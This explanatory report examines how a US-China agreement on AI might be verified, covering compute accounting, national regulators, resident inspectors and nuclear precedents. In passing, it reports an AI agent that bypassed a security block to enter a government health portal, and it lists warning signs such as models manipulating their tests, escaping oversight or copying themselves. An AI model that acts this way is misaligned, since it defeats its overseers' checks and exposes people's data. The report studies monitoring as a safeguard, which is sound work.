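# Verifying a US-China agreement on AI: domestic monitoring, random inspections, and limits on information sharing and intelligence

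## What the United States and China have agreed on AI and what would need checking

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments have long practised it in arms control, where inspectors count missiles and satellites photograph test sites. In artificial intelligence (AI), it would give the United States and China each some way to find out whether the other is obeying a shared rule on how companies and armed forces build or use the technology. As of early December 2026, the two countries have no verified AI agreement. Since 2024 their leaders have reached two understandings on military AI, opened a government dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has published a way to check any of these commitments.

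AI is harder to check than missiles partly because a finished system is easy to copy and hide. A modern AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training the model is much harder to hide, because specialised chips take weeks or months to adjust the weights. Later training runs can add to the model's abilities. Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or actions, can use the same chips in the same buildings.

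Compute is the processing power used for training and inference. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small city, so many verification proposals focus on compute rather than the model itself. They often include a compute threshold, an agreed amount of computation above which a country must declare a training run, open it to monitoring or refrain from it. A declaration is a party's formal statement of its relevant sites, chips or training runs.

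### What the two governments have agreed

The present talks follow an official dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to hold in 2023, under President Joe Biden. Its first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This account comes from *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by CCTV News, part of China's state broadcaster.

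AI returned to the leaders' agenda in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited China. It was the first visit by a US president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments. His statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), contains no rules and mentions no signed text. Two months later, the talks had not begun. A meeting expected in September would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

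That meeting was part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said at a briefing on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism (Qin 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Xi was in Washington that week for a summit with Trump, after which the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

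ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts from the two governments that differ in small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The American text also uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses AI. Trump prefers to call all AI super intelligence, so the term does not limit the dialogue to machines that outperform people.

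The incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Moscow-Washington hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told CCTV that as far as he knew it was already running. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the two sides also agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, though the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

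*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, proposed an agenda for the November session. People close to the Chinese negotiators had told the commentator that time was short in September and that specific questions would have to wait. Under the proposal, the two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not. The last item comes closer to verification than anything in the official texts, because penalising a government for not reporting an incident requires some way of discovering that incident. Neither government has publicly adopted the agenda.

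The American description of the dialogue was more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' report of his speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

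Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In public they differed on regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fullest version of his remarks, which are one side's oral account. Xi's public call for human control is compatible with them but too general to confirm the specific commitment Bessent described.

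On his return, Trump claimed more broadly that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. The remark comes from Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state agency, so the exact English wording is uncertain. Even on the most generous reading, it describes rules that the two sides have yet to write. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

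It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. In October, China's foreign ministry declined to give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent did not mention a session in the remarks after Shenzhen that AsiaOne carried. The two leaders should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has announced that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). AsiaOne describes tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce as the business left for Miami, and names no AI item.

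### Why checking became a live question

A promise to hold talks needs little verification, since each side can see whether the other turns up. Limits on what a country may build would need more. During 2026, people inside the industry began to ask for such limits. Employees of AI companies wrote a letter in July, and in September the heads of AI laboratories called for development to slow. ChinaTechNews reports that the Washington announcement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent figures in technology and politics for stricter regulation. A government that slows its own companies while the other country's companies carry on loses ground to its rival and gains nothing, so it will want to know whether those companies have slowed too.

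In the autumn, CCTV News presented two AI incidents to a Chinese audience as reasons for cooperation. On 28 September OpenAI apologised for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that had bypassed a security block in June while collecting Australian medical data and entered a government health portal. CCTV also relayed a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence analysis had led US forces to mistake an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. They were preparing to board it when an officer rechecked the analysis and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

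The same programme quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, comparing the present with the 1950s. Hinton argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that today no country wants AI to take over. This shared fear gives both governments a motive to make rules, but less reason to trust each other to keep them, because a government can fear the technology and still believe that its own AI programme is the safe one.

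### What an outsider would have to observe

Some rules would be much harder to verify than others. The table lists four rules that the two governments might adopt. Only the one on human control resembles anything their leaders have endorsed so far.

| Possible rule | What an outsider would have to observe | How a breach could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons | Who takes the decision inside a command system, and whether software can act without that person | A software change removes the human step |
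| Declaration of large training runs | The location of AI chips and the large computations they have performed | A developer trains at a secret site or on chips rented abroad |
| Limit on training | The size of each run, and whether chips are training a model or serving users | A developer splits up a run or passes it off as inference |
| Limit on automated AI research | What AI systems are working on inside a company | Staff record the research as ordinary software work |

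Human control is perhaps the hardest of these commitments to verify, though it is the easiest to make. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can have the same airframe, sensors and radio as one that does not. The difference lies in software and command procedures, which armed forces guard closely, and an update can change the software overnight. Satellites can show that a strike took place but not who or what chose the target.

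Bessent's wording leaves unclear which military decisions would need human involvement. In AsiaOne's account, he said in a single sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". An air-defence system that fires on an incoming missile without waiting for a person would breach the first standard but might comply with the second. The Lima statement is more precise because it covers one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and requires human control of it. Involvement is a weaker requirement than control. In the merchant-ship case, people were involved throughout, and the error still came within moments of causing a boarding operation. An inspector could confirm that an officer had signed an order without knowing whether the officer had exercised any judgment.

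Checking a duty to declare large training runs would require evidence from data centres rather than command posts. If China declared a run at a named site, an outsider could compare the declaration with the number of chips there, the site's electricity use and the records of the computation. If these matched, they would support the declaration, but they wouldn't show whether China had left out other runs. To check for undeclared runs, the outsider would need a reasonably complete record of where a country's AI chips are, including those abroad. Chinese organisations can rent computing power in overseas data centres, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in mid-November. A run under Chinese direction might therefore take place in a third country that hasn't signed the agreement.

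A limit on training requires all of this and also a measurement of the computation used. The computation in a run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent use. That speed is about the rating of Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described in November as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. A quarter as many chips would reach the same total in 360 days. An outsider who counts chips can therefore work out how fast a country could cross a threshold, but to tell whether it has done so, the outsider also needs to know what the chips have been doing and for how long.

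It is not always clear whether chips have been used for training or inference. In one common method of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which are technically inference. A treaty that limited training but not inference would have to specify how to classify this work. It would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold would permit more capable models over time.

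Automated AI research means using AI systems to write training code, design experiments and run them with little human help. People who want to limit it worry that such systems could speed up their own development beyond anyone's ability to supervise them. It has few physical signs that an outsider could detect, because the work can consist of inference and many small experiments, none of them near a compute threshold, on the same hardware that serves paying customers. Electricity readings and chip counts would therefore be of little use. The useful evidence would be the instructions a company gives its AI systems, the code they write and the results they obtain, which are among the records the company would least want a foreign rival to read. The rule would also need a dividing line that an inspector could apply to actual work records, since even an engineer who asks a model to correct a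 few lines of training code has automated a little AI research.

Proposals for gathering this evidence differ in who collects it and how much information they may obtain. Under domestic monitoring, each government supervises its own AI companies and data centres under national law. Inspections send foreign or international staff to the sites, either at random or in response to suspicion. Some proposals would also station foreign evaluators inside AI companies, though it is uncertain whether either government would allow this. Limited information sharing means that a check reveals only what is needed to verify compliance, such as whether a training run stayed below the threshold, while the code and weights remain with their owner. Under non-interference, each country promises not to obstruct the satellites and other means that the other already uses to watch it from outside, and not to hide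 relevant activity from them.

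## National monitoring with limited foreign checks

Each government can demand records from its own AI companies, send officials into their data centres and prosecute managers who lie to those officials. A foreign inspector would lack these powers, and supporters of national monitoring want an agreement to use them. Each state would legally require its companies to record their large training runs, and its own regulator, which already knows the companies, would check the records. The other state would receive only enough information to judge whether that regulator was doing its job.

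*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a regime of this kind. Its central rule bars anyone in the United States or China from carrying out a training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips (the types listed in the agreement) unless they declare it in advance and accept monitoring. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, offers the regime as a demanding test case and warns against putting it directly into practice, but it is detailed enough to show what each party would have to do.

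### One training run under Daley's regime

Daley does not specify a threshold. Suppose the two governments choose 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report a run. An American company plans a run like the one in the earlier example, in which 100,000 chips perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. The run will cross the threshold on the 29th day.

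The company must declare the run before it starts. It might tell its own government where the chips are, how many it will use, how much computation it plans and what abilities it expects the model to have. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"? (2025)* points out that advance notice can improve risk assessment and help others prepare, and that some details should go only to trusted recipients such as the home government. The government would then send a shorter declaration to a technical secretariat that the two countries would govern jointly.

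During the run, national law requires the company, as well as cloud providers and other operators of large computing clusters, to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. For example, each entry can include a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. This exposes later edits, but a company could still enter false information in the first place. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, therefore combines logs with checks that repeat a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust.

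The secretariat receives narrow reports drawn from these records. A monthly report on this run might give the number of chips in use, the hours they ran and the total computation, but not the model's design or the data. In 30 days, 100,000 chips can supply at most 72 million chip-hours, so a report of 90 million would show that the company had used undeclared chips.

Next, the secretariat compares the reports with an inventory of the country's chips. Suppose the inventory lists 120,000 chips at the site, while the reports account for 100,000. The other 20,000 may be broken, waiting for installation or serving customers. If the company were secretly using them for a second run at the same speed, that run would cross the threshold in about 145 days. The secretariat would ask the company and its regulator for an explanation. If the records still conflicted, it would request managed access, which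 is a visit under rules that let the host cover sensitive items. Without reading any code, inspectors could count the missing chips and see whether they were running.

If a company trained in secret on all 100,000 chips, it could finish the 90-day run before a quarterly report reached the secretariat. Daley notes that discovering a run after the company has trained and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning. The regime therefore needs evidence from the hardware during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and consequences agreed in advance. As consequences, Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending reciprocal market access.

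Other countries would also have to take part, because companies can rent chips abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a national regulator has legal authority over companies within its borders but limited reach beyond them. The agreement could make each government responsible for what its companies do abroad, but the secretariat would still need records from the foreign operator to check what the company had told its government.

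### Why warning may be easier to agree than a cap

A cap on capability would require both countries to agree on a level at which to stop, find a way to measure it, and accept whatever ranking existed when the cap took effect. Daley's regime is less demanding because a company may go ahead with a run above the threshold if it declares the run and accepts monitoring, and its rival learns that the run is happening. Cheating also brings a smaller reward than it would under a cap, since the main advantage of a secret run over a declared one is surprise.

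A government that suddenly discovers a much stronger foreign model may rush its own development or deploy military systems before testing them. Advance notice makes such shocks less frequent and gives the government time to ask questions and prepare its defences. In return, each side gives up some of its own secrecy.

The exchange works only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. As Daley frames it, the harm from an emergency response to a surprise must exceed the benefit of concealment. If the leading country believes a few months' advantage could bring lasting dominance, warning its rival would mean giving up that advantage. It would then have little reason to sign the agreement, even though the country behind would welcome it.

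It is doubtful that Washington accepts this condition. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, analysed in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025), aims to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance". But a government can want dominance without believing that one secret training run would secure it, and there is reason to doubt that any lead would last. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that the American lead in testing and safeguards is far from guaranteed, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less computing power. If the same is true of the models themselves, the country in front today has some reason to want warning of what the other is building.

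### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

A warning alone does not slow a dangerous project. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that the two governments also agree in advance which signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. When those signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work. The dangers include systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or help people cause biological or cyber catastrophes. Wagman thinks the two governments can agree on these dangers even while they disagree about censorship, privacy and military use.

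Some of the proposed signs would be much easier to check than others. An unusual increase in computing would show up in reports like Daley's. The other signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. To detect these, a regulator would need close access to a company's internal records and test results, and a foreign secretariat with only chip reports would have to trust the regulator. The brakes would also be harder to accept than a duty to warn, because they could stop a company just as it was about to pull ahead.

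Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, bases a model for AI enforcement on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where Wagman chaired the risk group. The FATF sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Governments require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments to a national authority. Experts from other countries then review how well each government's system works, and a poor result can make it harder for the country's banks to do business abroad. Wagman wants similar expert panels to assess both companies and states on AI. Those that comply would gain market access and cooperation, and those that repeatedly fail would face growing consequences. Wagman considers a US-China understanding essential but expects lasting pressure to come only from a broader coalition such as the G20.

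Both countries already accept this kind of review in finance. The FATF published an evaluation of the United States in 2016 and one of China in 2019, each after foreign experts visited and questioned officials. This is a useful precedent for letting outsiders judge a national supervisor, but reviews that come years apart work better for weaknesses in banking law, which change slowly, than for a training run that lasts three months.

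### What each government can see today

Daley and Wagman both assume that regulators know what their companies are training. The United States briefly moved toward this with Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report large training runs and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*).

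The current federal system is voluntary. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

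On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a two-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors could eventually produce the kind of evidence a treaty needs, but for now the accord doesn't require anyone to share their findings with a regulator or a foreign government.

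State law goes further in some respects. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither state requires a continuous record of chips and training computation. The future of such laws is uncertain, since the December 2025 order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from some states, according to Rubin and colleagues.

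China has more binding rules, though it wrote them largely for other purposes. Sheehan describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that began with control of online information and has since spread to the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents. Under interim measures from 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials can require the company to explain the source and amount of its training data and how the algorithm works. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a powerful model for internal use without being subject to them.

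Chinese testing has begun to cover more extreme dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva policy institute GCSP, cites a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia that requires tests for extreme risks before release. It adds that standards from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, take a similar approach. A test before release is still too late for Daley's purpose, because the training run is over by then.

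| Authority | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| US federal testers | Models that developers choose to submit, especially their cyber abilities | Runs and models that developers do not submit |
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Chip use and the progress of individual runs |
| CAC | Filings, assessments and training-data details for public services | Models that companies keep for internal use |

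Neither country's AI rules in the table would supply the chip inventories and running records that Daley's secretariat needs. Chinese companies already file with a regulator before they launch a service. China could build on that requirement, but it would have to make companies file before training and include internal models. The United States would need a new law or a revived federal reporting rule, and Trump has told companies to police themselves.

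### Auditing the regulator

Even a well-informed regulator may not be honest with foreigners. Governments want their companies to win, so a regulator that discovers an undeclared run has a motive to keep it quiet. If the run belongs to the armed forces, the government would be reporting on itself. A supervisor can also be close to political leaders. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's independent AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns in America about the centre's independence, and a Chinese official would have even less reason to trust it.

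Supporters of national monitoring answer that the other side need not trust the regulator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes many checks in which the monitored party makes a claim and grants enough access for the other to confirm it, so that it is hard to lie without getting caught. Here the claim is the regulator's records. The secretariat would check a random sample of entries against facts the regulator does not control, such as the number of chips on site or the manufacturer's sales records. For American chips in China, many of those sales records are in the United States. Chips made in China would be harder to trace because Beijing has authority over both the seller and the buyer.

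Nuclear safeguards have worked in this way for half a century. Under the standard agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a country without nuclear weapons keeps its own accounts of its nuclear material. Plant operators measure what arrives and leaves, take stock at regular intervals and report through a national authority. IAEA inspectors then audit the accounts and make their own measurements. The basic sum is simple:

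unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships 90 and finds 508 at the next stocktaking, 2 kilograms are missing from the accounts. Some discrepancy is normal, because plutonium sticks to equipment and instruments are imprecise. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which a country could make a bomb. The same accounting would work better for chips, which can be counted by serial number, but less well for computation, because two identical chips can do very different amounts of work in a month. An AI agreement would therefore need accounts of both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes usage reports and data-centre audits under domestic law, alongside an international agency modelled on the IAEA.

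North Korea's case shows that such an audit can catch a government in a false account. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Chemical analysis of samples taken by inspectors indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had found the discrepancy but had no power to resolve it, and Daley's secretariat would be in the same position if a government refused its request for managed access.

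Iraq kept a large enrichment programme out of its nuclear accounts altogether. Inspectors discovered it after the 1991 Gulf War, part of it at a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting regularly. Iraq's declared material had been in order, and the inspectors had lacked the authority to search freely for anything else. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. The AI equivalent of Iraq's programme would be a cluster that never entered the chip inventory, and finding it would depend on satellites and other outside monitoring.

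The nuclear model is hardest to apply to military computing. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China open only selected civilian sites to the IAEA and keep their weapons material out of its accounts. If they did the same with AI, either could move a forbidden run to a military data centre and still submit accurate records for its civilian sites. If they included military clusters, the secretariat would need at least a count of the chips in them and a report of any run above the threshold. Each government would then be telling its main rival how much computing power its armed forces have.

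## Foreign inspectors inside AI companies

Under national monitoring, a foreign government would see chip counts and computing totals, but not the code, experiment records or internal messages it would need to check a limit on automated AI research. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would let each other's inspectors read this material. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

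Choussat and Khoja respond to the common objection that a slowdown must wait for tamper-proof devices that can prove compliance without revealing secrets. They agree that such devices aren't ready and that a determined state could defeat the current ones. They would send inspectors instead and accept the loss of secrecy.

### What the inspectors could see and do

Each country would admit the other's inspectors to its leading AI companies and their data centres. The inspectors could examine hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to code, work logs, company messages and telemetry (the running record of what the chips are doing). Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's chief information security officer can see, but without the power to operate systems, such as by starting or altering a training run. Choussat and Khoja also want inspectors to be able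 to block the release of a model, which would require legal authority as well as read-only access.

To check a limit on automated research, the inspectors would sort a company's computing jobs by size and find out whether the largest were meant to make models more capable. They would also track how much compute the company used to run its own models internally. An agreement could cap the time an AI agent may work alone and forbid agents from launching training runs. The logs should show who or what launched each run.

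Post-training improves particular abilities after a model has learned from a very large body of general data. To enforce a limit on it, inspectors would measure the model's abilities before and after, and compare the gain with the agreed limit. They could also read the training tasks to see which abilities the company was trying to improve. Choussat and Khoja suggest a list of permitted subjects, including safety, medicine and formally verified code, which is mathematically proven to do what it should.

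That list would be hard to enforce, because a model that improves at verified code will probably improve at other code too, including code for AI research. Measurements of the gain are also unreliable. MIRI warns that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### Why supporters expect it to cost little

Choussat and Khoja argue that oversight would be cheap because AI companies already monitor their own work. Most record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they log experiments to track compute. Inspectors would need permission to read these records, and AI agents could search them for possible violations.

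A government might still hide a project outside the inspected companies. Choussat and Khoja reply that few firms make advanced chips, so auditors could compare their production and sales records with the compute each country declares.

The remaining drawback is the exposure of trade secrets, which they consider minor because those secrets already leak. Researchers change employers and publish papers, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. If one country pulled ahead, its rival would soon learn its methods anyway, so in their view formal access would change little.

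In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often take their place. For example, a chip that reports its own location needs strong protection, because anyone who extracts its secret key can fake the report. Inspectors could instead count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show if any are removed. MIRI thinks such visits could begin almost immediately.

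Substituting access for technology works best for things that people can see. A camera can show a chip leaving the building but not what the chip is computing. Inspectors would depend on logs from the host's computers for that, and a cheating government could edit them. It would have to keep the false logs consistent with the code, staff messages, electricity use and employees' interview answers, which is much harder than fooling one sensor. Even so, inspectors would want proof that the logs came from the chips, which would require some of the technology that access was supposed to replace.

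### Following thousands of experiments

Inspectors who sort jobs by size would catch a large training run but could miss research made up of small experiments. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine only the largest jobs, which account for 80 per cent of its computing. The jobs they don't examine would use the equivalent of 20,000 chips. At the speed and rate of use in the earlier example, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a week, enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of 2020, about fifteen times.

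AI agents could read the smaller jobs' logs, but each side would have to trust them. The host could instruct agents it supplied to overlook a violation, and it would worry about what the inspectors' own agents copied.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American developer. Treaty inspectors would face a similar question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. The team also studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

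METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's scores on one index of model ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. If a treaty had barred companies from progressing at more than twice their earlier rate, these inspectors could not have determined whether Anthropic had broken it.

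Access still revealed something that outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its risk report, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

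A team of treaty inspectors could be much larger and stay for years, but it would face the same ambiguity if the rule depended on a rate of progress. A ban on agents launching training runs would be easier to judge, because whether a person launched a given run is a yes-or-no question.

### Whether leaks make access harmless

Anthropic acts as though it still has secrets worth protecting. It removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may overestimate the value of its secrets, but it would have had little reason to remove its methods if its competitors already knew them.

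Stolen information is also less useful than a treaty inspector's access. A spy may obtain one research paper or part of a program without knowing whether it is current, while an inspector would see the latest version and could ask its author how it works. A company can respond to theft by improving its security, but under whole-lab inspection it would have to keep letting inspectors in. If each government could already learn everything about the other's laboratories from leaks, neither would need inspectors. Choussat and Khoja's case therefore depends on leaks revealing methods fairly well but not reliably showing whether a company is obeying the rules.

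Read-only access prevents sabotage but not copying. Copying matters most for model weights, which Choussat and Khoja do not include in their list of what inspectors would read. An agreement would need to exclude them explicitly. Even without the weights, code and messages could show a rival how to train a similar model or where the company's defences were weak.

### Military work at the same company

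Choussat and Khoja don't explain what inspectors should do about classified work. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages its companies to serve the armed forces. The same engineers, chips and underlying model may support both a public chatbot and a military system. A foreign inspector who could read every internal message would learn about the military customer.

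The host could keep classified work in a closed area, but it might also move forbidden research there. An agreement could cap the number of chips in that area. For example, 5,000 chips at the earlier speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than a year. A cap would help enforce a limit on training if inspectors could count the chips and confirm that no others were connected to them. It would be less useful for enforcing a limit on automated research, because 5,000 chips can run many small experiments.

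### The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors live beside missile plants under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country. From July 1988, American inspectors monitored the factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The monitoring continued after the Soviet Union dissolved and ended in 2001, when the treaty's thirteen-year limit expired.

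Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two had similar first stages, so the Americans needed to check that no SS-20s were leaving among the SS-25s. They patrolled the perimeter and examined vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They could also open a few missile canisters each year, but they had no right to enter the production buildings.

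Even this limited task led to a serious dispute in March 1990. The two sides disagreed over how the Americans should operate an X-ray machine for looking inside the canisters, and Soviet officials moved missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors use it. The governments later agreed on the procedures, and the inspectors stayed.

Votkinsk and Magna show that rivals can accept resident inspectors at military plants for more than a decade. But those inspectors were checking whether a large object was leaving through a gate. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a team at a data-centre door counting the chips going in and out. Inspecting a whole lab would be more like letting the Americans read the engineers' papers in the Votkinsk design office.

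### The evaluators promised in September

American AI companies have recently chosen to give outsiders that more intrusive kind of access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for independent evaluators who would work inside the companies. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators with "employee-like access".

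In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. For the assessment that began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

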